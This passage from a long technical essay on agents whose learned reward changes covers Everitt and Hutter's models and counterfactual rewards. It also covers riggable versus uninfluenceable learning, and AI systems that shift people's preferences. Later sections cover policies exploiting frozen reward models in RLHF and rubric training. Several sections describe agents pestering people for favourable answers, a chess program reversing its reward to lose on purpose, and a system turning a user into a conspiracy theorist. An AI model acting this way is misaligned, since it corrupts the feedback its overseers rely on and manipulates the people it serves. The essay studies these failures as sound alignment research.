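Rₜ(aod₁:ₖ) = RPₜ(ao₁:ₖ | d₁:ₖ)

The formula for the stationary reward function ended in d₁:ₜ₋₁, the data from before the current step. Here the data run up to step k, the step the agent is scoring, so they include data the agent has only simulated.

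The agent now gives a particular course of events the same score at every step. In an earlier example, the household robot planned to do laundry worth 5 points, but dropped it when its owner sent an answer that raised the value of vacuuming the hallway from 4 points to 6. With a dynamic reward function, the robot scores vacuuming the hallway at 6 from the start in every simulated future that contains this answer. It plans to do the laundry unless the owner sends such an answer, and to vacuum the hallway if she does. If the robot discounts exponentially, the general argument for consistency applies again, because the rule for scoring whole histories stays the same from step to step.

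Everitt and Hutter note that agents that learn by trial and error, without a model of the world, already optimise something close to this.

The disadvantage is that the agent again has a direct incentive to corrupt its data. Suppose that in the bridge example, building at A still subtracts 4 but building at B subtracts 6. During the first step, the agent can either wait quietly for the person's answer or pester them until they say "A". The predictor treats every answer as accurate, however the agent obtained it.

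- Waiting quietly is worth 0.6 × (10 − 4 − 1) + 0.4 × (10 − 6 − 1) = 4.2.
- Pestering is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, since the answer is always "A".
- Starting at A without waiting is worth 3.6.

The agent therefore pesters the person. But the person wants a bridge at A in only six cases out of ten, so the result is really worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 − 1 = 1 on average. The agent is time-consistent, because it planned from the start to pester the person and build at A, and it does both.

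### One set of beliefs

Pestering pays only because the agent's two components disagree. Its model of the world predicts that a pestered person will say "A" whatever they want, while its reward predictor treats the same answer as proof that they want A. An integrated Bayesian agent has no such disagreement, because it holds one probability distribution over the world and over a fixed true reward function, and updates both by Bayes' rule. Its reward predictor is

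RP(ao₁:ₖ | d₁:ₖ) = Σ P(R | aod₁:ₖ) × R(ao₁:ₖ)

The sum runs over every reward function R that might be the true one. The agent scores the history under each R and weights that score by how probable R would be after the whole history.

This agent predicts that an answer obtained by pestering will carry no information. After hearing such an answer, it would still assign A a probability of 0.6. It therefore chooses to wait quietly, which it values at 4.2, over pestering, which it values at 6 − 4 − 1 = 1.

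In the original bridge example, where both sites subtract 4, the integrated agent also waits. It then builds the right bridge whatever the answer is and gets 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, while the current-reward agent starts at A and averages 4.4. If the person answers only when asked, the integrated agent asks. Asking is worth 5 and building at A without an answer is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the agent would still ask if the question subtracted 3 points instead of 1.

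The agent also has no reason to avoid a user who might correct it. In the 12-step grid with rocks and diamonds, the change-foreseeing robot took a detour around the user to protect its reward for rocks. An integrated agent that is unsure whether the user wants rocks or diamonds, and expects the user to tell it, would take the short route past the user. If the user wants rocks, the short route earns 20 points and the detour 18. If the user wants diamonds, the short route earns 11 and the detour nothing. The agent therefore takes the short route however confident it is that the user wants rocks.

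### Why the agent cannot expect to be persuaded

The general reason why an integrated agent does not steer its data is the law of total expectation. Let P(R) be the agent's present probability that R is the true reward function, π a policy, and d the data that might arrive under that policy. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability after seeing d will be

P(R | d, π) = P(R) × P(d | R, π) / P(d | π)

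To find the probability it expects to hold later, the agent multiplies each of these values by P(d | π), the chance of seeing d, and adds them up:

Σ P(d | π) × P(R | d, π) = P(R) × Σ P(d | R, π) = P(R)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. The result does not depend on the policy, so no policy can make the agent expect to become more confident in R.

Suppose the agent asks a leading question. A person who wants A says "A" nine times out of ten, and a person who wants B says "A" half the time. The agent will hear "A" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it does, its probability for A rises only from 0.6 to 0.54/0.74, or about 0.73. If it hears "B", the probability falls to 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. The expected probability is 0.74 × 0.73 + 0.26 × 0.23, which is still 0.6. The leading question makes the answer "A" more likely but also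 makes it weaker evidence that the person wants A.

The agent doesn't need accurate beliefs for this argument to work. If it wrongly believed that pestered people answer sincerely, it would expect to hear "A" only six times out of ten, so it would see no advantage in pestering. But it might pester someone for another reason, and the answer would then mislead it.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent, like the one with a stationary reward function, is indifferent between two policies that differ only in their data. For this agent, the policies must also match under every possible true reward function. They call this set-up "somewhat contrived" because better data normally let an agent fit its actions more closely to what the person wants. The agent will therefore usually prefer policies that leave its data intact, though Everitt and Hutter do not claim that it always will.

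Such an agent can still end up valuing the wrong things. If its only data are reward signals, the hypothesis that a state is good may predict the same rewards as the hypothesis that the state corrupts the signal. No amount of such data can then distinguish the two, and the agent may come to prefer the corrupted state. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider decoupled data essential here too. The main drawback they see is practical, because engineers like to build systems from separate components and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation.

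### Keeping the predictor separate

Everitt and Hutter offer two ways to keep a separate predictor without giving the agent a direct incentive to corrupt its data. One is a counterfactual reward function, which scores the agent's plan with the data it would have received if it had followed some default policy from the beginning:

Rₜ(aod₁:ₖ) = Σ P(d̃₁:ₖ | aod₁:ₖ, default policy) × RPₜ(ao₁:ₖ | d̃₁:ₖ)

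Here d̃ is the imagined data. The agent uses its real experience to judge what those data would have been, but the real data are never an input to the predictor. As with the dynamic reward function, the score of a history does not depend on when the agent computes it, so the agent is consistent.

If the default policy is to wait quietly, an agent that pesters the person learns nothing about what they would have said if left alone. It therefore still gives A a probability of 0.6 and values pestering at 1, as the integrated agent does. This works even if the predictor isn't Bayesian or especially good.

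But the agent can learn only what the default policy would have revealed. Suppose the person in the original bridge example answers only when asked, and the default policy never asks. The imagined data then contain no answer, so the agent values asking at 1 and starting at A at 2. Like the current-reward agent, it never asks. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that is random or seeks knowledge. The agent must also simulate the imagined data and train the predictor on them, in principle at every step.

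The other method keeps the dynamic reward function but limits the policies the agent may choose from. The agent may follow a policy only if, for every possible true reward function, the probability it expects the predictor to assign afterward equals the probability the predictor assigns now. In the bridge example, the predictor currently gives A a probability of 0.6. If the agent waits quietly, the expected future probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the policy is allowed. If it pesters, the expected probability is 1, so the policy is not allowed. For an integrated agent, every policy would be allowed, by the law of total expectation.

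The test can also reject honest policies. Suppose the agent has overheard the person say that they want B, but the predictor hasn't. If the agent waits quietly, it expects the predictor's probability for A to fall from 0.6 to 0, so waiting fails the test. Everitt and Hutter admit that sometimes no policy may pass, for instance when the agent can predict perfectly what the predictor will come to believe. It helps somewhat to compare the expected belief with the one expected under a default policy, because waiting quietly then passes if it is the default. The test still requires both components to use Bayesian reasoning, and Everitt and Hutter are not sure that it would be easier to build than an integrated agent.

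### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions of learning that an agent cannot steer. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1, because the banker's reward function is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is unriggable if, after any history, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same under every policy. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, so that learning the reward function just means learning which environment the agent is in.

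Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what the parents might say:

- If the parents always agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent leads to each career half the time. But it is influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on whom the child asks.
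- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every reward function. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. But asking the father scores higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses such an action.

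The researchers also trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one square above the start and a stethoscope one square below. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker's function, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and weights the two functions equally if it asks neither. A counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother, which the researchers treat as correct.

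| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own scoring | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

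In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only the visit makes the banker's function count in full. In the second, it avoids both parents because asking would change its reward function to the doctor's, while without asking it still values the money at half of 10. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the agent goes to the father because he is nearer, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

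All these agents are time-consistent because each one maximises a single fixed function of the complete history, namely the reward given by whatever reward function it has learned by the end. Consistency therefore does not show that an agent is learning what people want.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate its reward when its learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is rewarded for winning and plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it gains when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses its reward. This passes the simple test on expected beliefs, because the two possible reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, are equally likely whether or not the program does this. Everitt and Hutter's proof uses a stricter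 condition, in which the beliefs must match for every individual sequence of actions and observations.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and the same best policy. The counterpart can use strange-looking reward functions. For the child whose parents answer by coin toss, it assigns a world in which both say "banker" one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. The chess program's counterpart has the same best policy as the original, so it would also lose on purpose, and the converse does not make such behavior less of a problem.

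Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual question. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. Designers can prevent this by telling it to maximise the function that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, because writing its own note gives it no evidence about that function. But they have to settle the details in advance, such as what counts as asking and who counts as a parent in the child example. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to be able to modify it may have to give up some protection against steering.

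### When there is nothing fixed to learn

The most serious objection to the integrated Bayesian agent is that it assumes one true reward function, which stays the same while the agent gathers evidence. The derivation above used P(R) rather than P(R | π), which assumes that the agent's choices cannot change what the person wants. If they can, an agent may correctly expect the person to want something else later, and may act to bring that about. Its data would still be accurate, and it would not have deceived anyone about the facts.

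*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, models this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world.

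In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to being shown the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown them. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system acts once a day for ten days.

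| What the system does | Total by Bob's initial preferences | Total by his preferences each day |
|---|---|---|
| Never shows the theories | 100 | 100 |
| Shows them every day | −1,000 | 800 |

If the system scores each day by what Bob wants that day, turning him into a conspiracy theorist loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so the system converts him. This is the best policy whenever the system plans for at least three days. If it scores every day by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, this second method leads it to show him theories every day. If he recovered by chance, the system would try to convert him back.

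A designer might try to save the Bayesian approach by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the world. The agent could then learn, in the usual way, one fixed reward function that depends on that state. Carroll and colleagues reply that the obvious version of this proposal scores each day by Bob's preferences on that day, so the system would again convert Bob. Other versions are possible, but to pick one, the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts, and that decision does not follow from data about Bob's preferences.

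Another response is that Bob may have deeper, stable preferences, such as the ones he would have if he were fully informed and calm. An agent could treat his changing answers as imperfect evidence of these preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such preferences always exist, or that anyone could recover them if they do. A learning method would need to know accurately how each bias distorts people's answers, and nobody can put a person into an ideal state of mind and ask them directly.

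They strengthen the point with a second example that has the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can push her to exercise. When tired, she does not want it to, but once she is energised, she wants it to push her even on days when she is tired. Many people would think the trainer should push Diana, but that the system should leave Bob alone. No rule based only on rewards and transitions can give both answers. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but it would have to include whatever makes one influence legitimate and the other not.

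Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. One resembles the counterfactual reward function because it scores events by the preferences people would have developed if the system had done nothing. This would protect Bob but keep the trainer from helping Diana. A more cautious objective allows only policies that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. For both Bob and Diana, inaction is the only policy that meets this condition.

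The agent remains time-consistent despite this objection. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer decides how to score whole histories, including the person's changing cognitive states, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function and the same best policies. Time-inconsistency returns only if the designer doesn't decide how to score histories and instead has an agent that ignores future preference changes adopt the person's latest preferences at every step.

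In a third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. While he has the ambition, a change-ignoring agent encourages him to write. Once he is a poet and dislikes it, the agent stops. If he then gave up poetry and the ambition returned, the agent would encourage him again, and the cycle could continue as long as his wishes kept changing.

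## Reward models that are retrained during training

The agents discussed so far mostly act in imaginary flats and small grids. Many working systems share the features that worried Everitt and Hutter: people's judgments train a reward model, new judgments update it, and the policy always trains on the latest version. If the argument applied directly to these systems, we would expect some of them to abandon half-finished tasks after an update.

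### The training loop

In an influential early version of the loop, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system chose pairs of video clips of this behavior, each one to two seconds long, and a person picked the better clip.
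3. The reward predictor trained on the choices collected so far.

The predictor gives every step of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to x for one clip and y for the other, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first clip is eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ). For example, totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the person's choices.

Christiano and colleagues noted that the reward might change while the policy was learning from it, so they preferred algorithms that cope well with such changes. In the robot tasks, they also adjusted a term that rewards varied actions, because a policy that settles on particular actions too early may explore too little when the reward changes.

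Language models can go through a similar loop. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), InstructGPT's developers first taught the model to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on human feedback, and finally trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers can repeat the last two stages, using new answers from the improved model and new human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, instead uses one existing reward model for all the rewards in its human-preference stage.

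### The cost of freezing the reward

A designer could avoid time-inconsistency by training the reward predictor first and never updating it. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent visits different situations as it improves, so a predictor trained on early clips alone captures only part of the true reward. Early clips of Pong come from an untrained player and probably show many lost points and few good attacks.

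In the endless rally, the predictor never changed, so the agent had no reason to drop an earlier plan. It followed a consistent plan for an incomplete reward function, like the agent that watches a random screen forever. Endless postponement looks similar but has a different cause.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* suggests another explanation. The 2017 system had no KL penalty, which language model training often includes to discourage the model from moving too far from a reference version. The commenter thinks this may be enough to explain why the system failed with a frozen predictor.

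But a small penalty does not always prevent the problem. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Cooper* when they trained two small language models on mathematics problems. Their reward model judged each answer against a reference answer. They froze the reward model in one version of the experiment and updated it at every training step in another. They also tried a fixed program that checks answers by rule. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

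| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Rule-based program | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen model's training reward rose to nearly 1, the maximum, around step 120, while its accuracy on one of the tests fell sharply. It had found answers that the reward model wrongly accepted. The rule-based program was also fixed but worked almost as well as the updated reward model, so the frozen reward model failed because the Qwen model could exploit its errors, not simply because it was fixed.

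To update the reward model, Hong and colleagues took answers that the rule-based program accepted, had a language model turn each into a wrong answer, and trained the reward model to score the original higher. The program rejects many correct answers, but about 96% of those it accepts are correct, so the training examples were fairly reliable. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7%, fluctuating by less than 0.5%. This is good evidence that the updates did not damage the reward model overall, but it does not show how often an update changed which answer scored best, because the scores of individual answers can change while average accuracy stays constant.

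### Old experience with old rewards

An agent that learns repeatedly from stored experience has another problem after an update, because its memory still contains the old rewards. Suppose the household robot remembers vacuuming the hallway 100 times. It stored 90 of these memories when the reward was 4 and 10 after the predictor had raised it to 6. If it learns from the average, it values the hallway at 4.2 and keeps choosing laundry, which is worth 5, although the current predictor assigns the hallway a higher reward.

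*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring all stored experience after every update of the reward predictor. In tests on simulated walking robots, updates came every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 episodes. Over ten runs, rescoring significantly improved the performance of a four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons between clips of its behavior. A scripted teacher made the comparisons using the true reward, which the robot could not see. Performance improved further when the robot first explored with a bonus for new states, partly because its varied behavior gave the teacher more informative clips to compare.

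Rescoring makes the robot more like a current-reward agent, since it evaluates all its experience with the latest predictor. But the robot still does not plan for the next update and remains time-inconsistent. Rescoring may even make it change course sooner after an update.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which outdated rewards played a part. A language model repeatedly changed a "shaping" reward, which is a reward for moving towards promising states. If the value assigned to each state stays fixed, an agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, apart from discounting, so shaping gives no policy an advantage. The gains and losses no longer cancel if the values change in between. The shaping reward was about 5% as large as the task reward, so the paper attributes the failure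 to the changes and not to the reward's size. It lists outdated stored rewards as one of four interacting mechanisms, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

Many recent systems grade answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model applies. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every answer scores 0.9, the policy learns nothing from that question. A fixed rubric can therefore stop being useful once the policy's answers meet all the criteria.

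*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updated the rubrics at every training step. Its model searches for information and writes long answers with citations. After it has written several answers to a question, another language model compares them and proposes new criteria. These can reward useful information found in one answer, or penalise tricks such as copying whole passages to make citations look accurate. The system removes added criteria on which all answers score the same, and keeps those that best distinguish the answers. It never removes the criteria it wrote for each question before training. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

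Removing a criterion that every answer meets has no immediate effect, because the criterion adds the same amount to each score. But if the policy later stops meeting it, nothing penalises the lapse until the system adds a similar criterion. In principle, the policy could lose and relearn the same behaviour several times. The permanent criteria reduce this risk.

Updating a reward model frequently does not guarantee a useful reward. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first tested a method in which one model alternates between answering questions and writing rubrics, with a fixed number of training steps for each role. All the answers in a group received the same reward in 32% of groups at step 200, 27% to 29% between steps 400 and 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Over the second half of training, the model's average score on five tests rose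 only from 60.8 to 61.0.

Their remedy was to use the rewards to decide when to change the rubric. The system starts training the rubric writer when too many groups have uniformly high rewards, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. It adjusts the thresholds for both switches during training to keep each kind of phase near a chosen length. If the answers in a group are nearly identical, the system doesn't use that group to train the rubric writer, because equal scores don't then mean that the rubric is at fault. This method did better than the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

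*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates both the policy and the rubric writer at every training step. A rubric writer rewarded only for distinguishing between answers might invent arbitrary criteria, so *EvoRubrics* also rewards it for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. Each answer's reward is its average score under several rubrics, which makes the reward less sensitive to any one rubric.

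A reward can also change without retraining the reward model. Suppose an answer earns a point for each comparison answer it beats. If the current policy writes the comparison answers, the same answer earns fewer points as the policy improves. *RRC* (2026) argues for taking the comparison answers from a fixed reference policy, which keeps the reward the same between updates.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) reports that adding criteria during training improves results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single revision in a system that writes video scripts. The experimenters copied a partly trained policy and trained both copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. The revised rubric led to higher final scores in all three video styles they tested. These comparisons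 show that updates can improve the final product, but they don't test whether an update would disrupt a task already in progress.

### Why most of these systems finish their tasks

Most of the language model systems above apply the reward only after an answer is complete. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the model can make up to ten calls to its search tools before it answers, but the evolving criteria for that training step do not exist until the answers are finished. Training runs one step behind answer generation, so the policy may already have changed slightly by the time it learns from a completed answer.

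The policy also has no unfinished plan to abandon at the update, because it starts the next answer from a new prompt. Similarly, the household robot could safely receive a new reward function every night if it always finished its jobs by evening. It might prefer the laundry on Monday and the hallway on Tuesday, but the change would never make it leave wet clothes in the machine.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) first trains the policy, then holds it fixed while training the reward model on the policy's new answers. The policy may still learn habits that a later reward model penalises, which slows learning but doesn't interrupt any individual task.

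A standard can change during a task without causing time-inconsistency. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model learns to hold supportive conversations, and a rubric generator that has already finished training writes new criteria for each turn based on the conversation so far. The changes therefore follow one fixed rule, like the tastes of the diner who dislikes eating the same meal twice in a row. If developers retrained the generator during the conversation, the rule itself would change.

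The Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues had less protection against reward changes within an episode. The reward predictor kept training while the agent played, so the reward could change in the middle of a game. The experiments also hid the ends of games from the agent, which made its experience one continuous episode.

However, the agent planned only a short way ahead. Its discount factor was 0.99 per step, at about 15 steps per second, so a reward five seconds away counted less than half as much as an immediate one. After the first 500 human comparisons, about 5,000 more arrived over 50 million steps, or one per 10,000 steps on average. Even if that total counts steps across all 16 games running in parallel, the average gap was about 40 seconds of play in each game. The gaps were shorter early in training, and the predictor also kept learning from old comparisons, so small changes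 could come at any time. Still, most plans were probably over before much new human feedback could affect them.

### When the protection would fail

Updating between tasks protects an agent only if its tasks are shorter than the time between updates. Suppose a language model agent needs three days to write a program in either of two designs, and it saves its unfinished work. Each day of work subtracts 1 from the reward. The reward model scores one design at 10 and the other at 6, and the scores swap every night. After each swap, the developers retrain the agent fully on the new scores, and the agent does not expect further changes.

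On the first day, the agent starts design A, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The next morning, A needs two more days of work and finishing it is worth 6 − 2 = 4, while starting B is worth 7. If the agent cannot reuse its work on A, it drops A and starts B. The following morning, it returns to A and has to start from the beginning. It can keep switching forever without finishing a program. If the developers updated the agent only between programs, it would finish one every three days.

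The unfinished plan stays in the folder after the agent is retrained. Notes, a task list or a long conversation could likewise let a new version of the policy continue work that an earlier version began. Updating the reward model in the middle of a task could also affect an agent that never changes its policy but uses the reward model to search for the best next action, because the agent would then score the rest of its plan differently.

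As with the dentist appointments, the agent would postpone forever only if the preference kept reversing. If the reward model in the example switched only once, the agent would waste one day and then complete design B.

### No reports of abandoned plans

None of these papers reports an agent abandoning a plan because someone had updated its reward model. Their results concern test scores, exploited rewards, unstable learning and rubrics that no longer distinguish between answers. An agent might also leave a task unfinished because a tool fails or time runs out, but that would not support Everitt and Hutter's argument. The evidence so far shows that retraining a reward model can be useful and that a frozen one can fail badly, but not how often retraining would interrupt longer tasks.

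Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment in *RARE*. They could stop an agent halfway through a long task and make three copies of it with the same files and notes. The first copy would continue without further training, the second would first train with an updated reward model, and the third would first train for the same amount with the old one. The third copy is a control, since further training alone might change how an agent continues. If the second copy dropped work that the other two finished, the researchers could attribute the difference to the updated reward model, provided that they repeated the test often enough to rule out chance.

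## How small and how rare the changes must be

Everitt and Hutter qualify their dentist comparison by saying that the problem may be less bad if consecutive reward functions differ only slightly, because minor adjustments to the agent's plans may be enough. They don't say how slight the differences must be or how often they may occur. The calculations below are new and use invented numbers, except for results credited to a source.

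### What the old plan can lose

If an update changes the reward for any step by at most e, and the agent has H steps left to plan for, then without discounting the total reward for any plan changes by at most eH. The old plan can lose up to eH, and a rival plan can gain up to eH. Since the rival was no better than the old plan before the update, it can be ahead by at most 2eH afterwards.

In symbols, V is a plan's value before the update and V′ its value afterwards. If π is the old best plan and π′ the new one, then

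V′(π) ≥ V(π) − eH ≥ V(π′) − eH ≥ V′(π′) − 2eH

The outer steps use the limit on the change, and the middle step holds because π was the best plan before the update.

With ten steps left and e = 0.1, the old plan falls short by at most 2 points. The shortfall is exactly 2 if the old plan was tied with another at 10 points and the update lowers every reward in the old plan by 0.1 and raises every reward in the other by 0.1, which leaves them at 9 and 11. Most updates cause a smaller shortfall. If the two plans share six steps, the update affects those steps equally in both, so only the other four count and the limit is 0.8. An update that raises every reward by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of plans of equal length.

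For an agent that discounts exponentially and has no final step, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. It equals 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If e = 0.01, the old plan can fall short by 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and by 2 when γ = 0.99, so the same update can matter more for a far-sighted agent.

The bound supports only part of Everitt and Hutter's remark. An agent loses little if it ignores a small update and finishes its old plan, but it may make a large adjustment if it replans. If one design for a program scores 7.00 and a completely different one scores 6.99, an update that changes each score by 0.01 can reverse their order, and the agent would then discard the whole first design to gain 0.01.

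### When the next action stays the same

The lead of an action is the value of the best plan that starts with it, minus the value of the best plan that starts with anything else. An update changes each of these values by at most eH, so it reduces the lead by at most 2eH. If the lead is larger than 2eH, the agent's next action stays the same.

The household robot from the first section had to choose between laundry worth 5 and a hallway worth 4, with two steps left and a discount factor of one half. Here 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 replaces H, so no update smaller than 1/3 can reverse a lead of 1. The robot also kept to its plan when the owner's answer raised the hallway's reward by 0.5, which is more than 1/3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the action to stay the same, because it allows for an update that changes every reward in the worst direction.

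Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, prove a related result for environments whose rewards and dynamics drift smoothly. While the best action's lead, which they call the "action gap", stays above zero, a small enough drift leaves the best action unchanged in every state. If only the rewards drift, by a total of e, and no tie occurs along the way, action values change by at most e/(1 − γ), which is the discounted form of eH. At a tie, a tiny change can switch the best action. An agent that stays near a tie may switch back and forth, which they call chattering.

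Their analysis also shows why the total amount of change is a poor guide to how hard an environment is to follow. An environment that drifts back and forth across a tie is much harder to follow than one that drifts equally far but steadily in one direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a method that estimates how fast the rewards are drifting, whether the drift is accelerating and how close the agent is to a tie, then adjusts the speed of learning or the amount of planning accordingly. In their experiments, it tracked the changes better than similar methods with fixed settings, and it helped most when the environment oscillated or often switched the best action.

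### Small losses that add up

The bound of 2eH applies to one update, and an agent that receives many updates can lose far more in total. In the next example, doing a task takes away 10 points for effort and then yields 0.9 points a day until day 100. Doing it on day 1 is worth 90 − 10 = 80 points, and each day of delay reduces that by 0.9.

Every morning, the agent overrates the penalty for doing the task that day by 1 point, but judges the penalty on later days correctly. The task therefore seems to carry a penalty of 11 today and 10 tomorrow. Waiting seems to save 1 point and loses only 0.9, so the agent plans to do the task tomorrow. It makes the same comparison each morning and waits for 88 days, which loses 79.2 points. On day 89, the task is still worth 12 × 0.9 − 10 = 0.8, but it no longer seems worthwhile either today or tomorrow, so the agent gives it up, bringing the total loss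 to 80 points.

The agent makes no big mistake on any of the first 88 days. On day 2, for instance, it values doing the task as planned at 78.1 and waiting another day at 78.2, so yesterday's plan is only 0.1 worse than the new best plan, well within the bound. The adjustment is also minor, since the agent moves one task by one day. Small differences and minor adjustments can therefore add up to the worst case that Everitt and Hutter describe.

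The agent postpones the task only if it overrates today's cost by more than the 0.9 it loses by waiting a day. If it overrated that cost by 0.8 instead of 1, it would do the task on day 1. An agent that reconsiders more often loses less with each delay, so a smaller change is enough to make it wait. One that replans every hour loses only 0.9/24, or about 0.04, by waiting until the next hour, so it can postpone the task indefinitely by overrating the cost of the present hour by just 0.04.

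People can lose out in the same way. Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) models a series of decisions that each cause only a small loss but can together have a large effect. It applies the idea to savings, crime, substance abuse, politics and bureaucracies. In his best-known example, Akerlof was living in India and had to send a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. He expected this to take a whole working day, according to Rediff's *The Nobel Prize and the India connection* (2013). As The New Yorker recounts, he decided every morning for more than eight months to send the box the next morning. Shortly before he went home, he added the clothes to another friend's shipment.

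Akerlof's explanation is "salience", which makes nearby events seem more important than they are. Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, reply that standard economics can explain his examples, since rational people also make mistakes when information is costly. The box could fit either account. It's reasonable to wait if you expect a friend to travel home soon, and a friend's shipment did eventually solve the problem. But Akerlof wasn't waiting for a friend, because he repeatedly planned to send the box the next day and then dropped the plan.

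The daily error of 1 point does so much damage because it always favors delay. Present bias also always favors delay, but errors in a learned reward may not always do so. If the agent were equally likely each morning to overrate or underrate today's cost by 1, it would do the task on the first morning when the cost seemed low. On average, it would wait one day and lose 0.9 points, even though its errors would be just as large and frequent.

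The problem would also go away if the agent kept its existing plan unless a new one seemed better by at least, say, 0.2. On day 2, waiting seems better by only 0.1, so the agent would do the task then and earn 79.1. But the agent would also ignore small corrections from people, so a designer who uses such a threshold has to make sure that important corrections change the scores by more than the threshold.

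### Work that stays done

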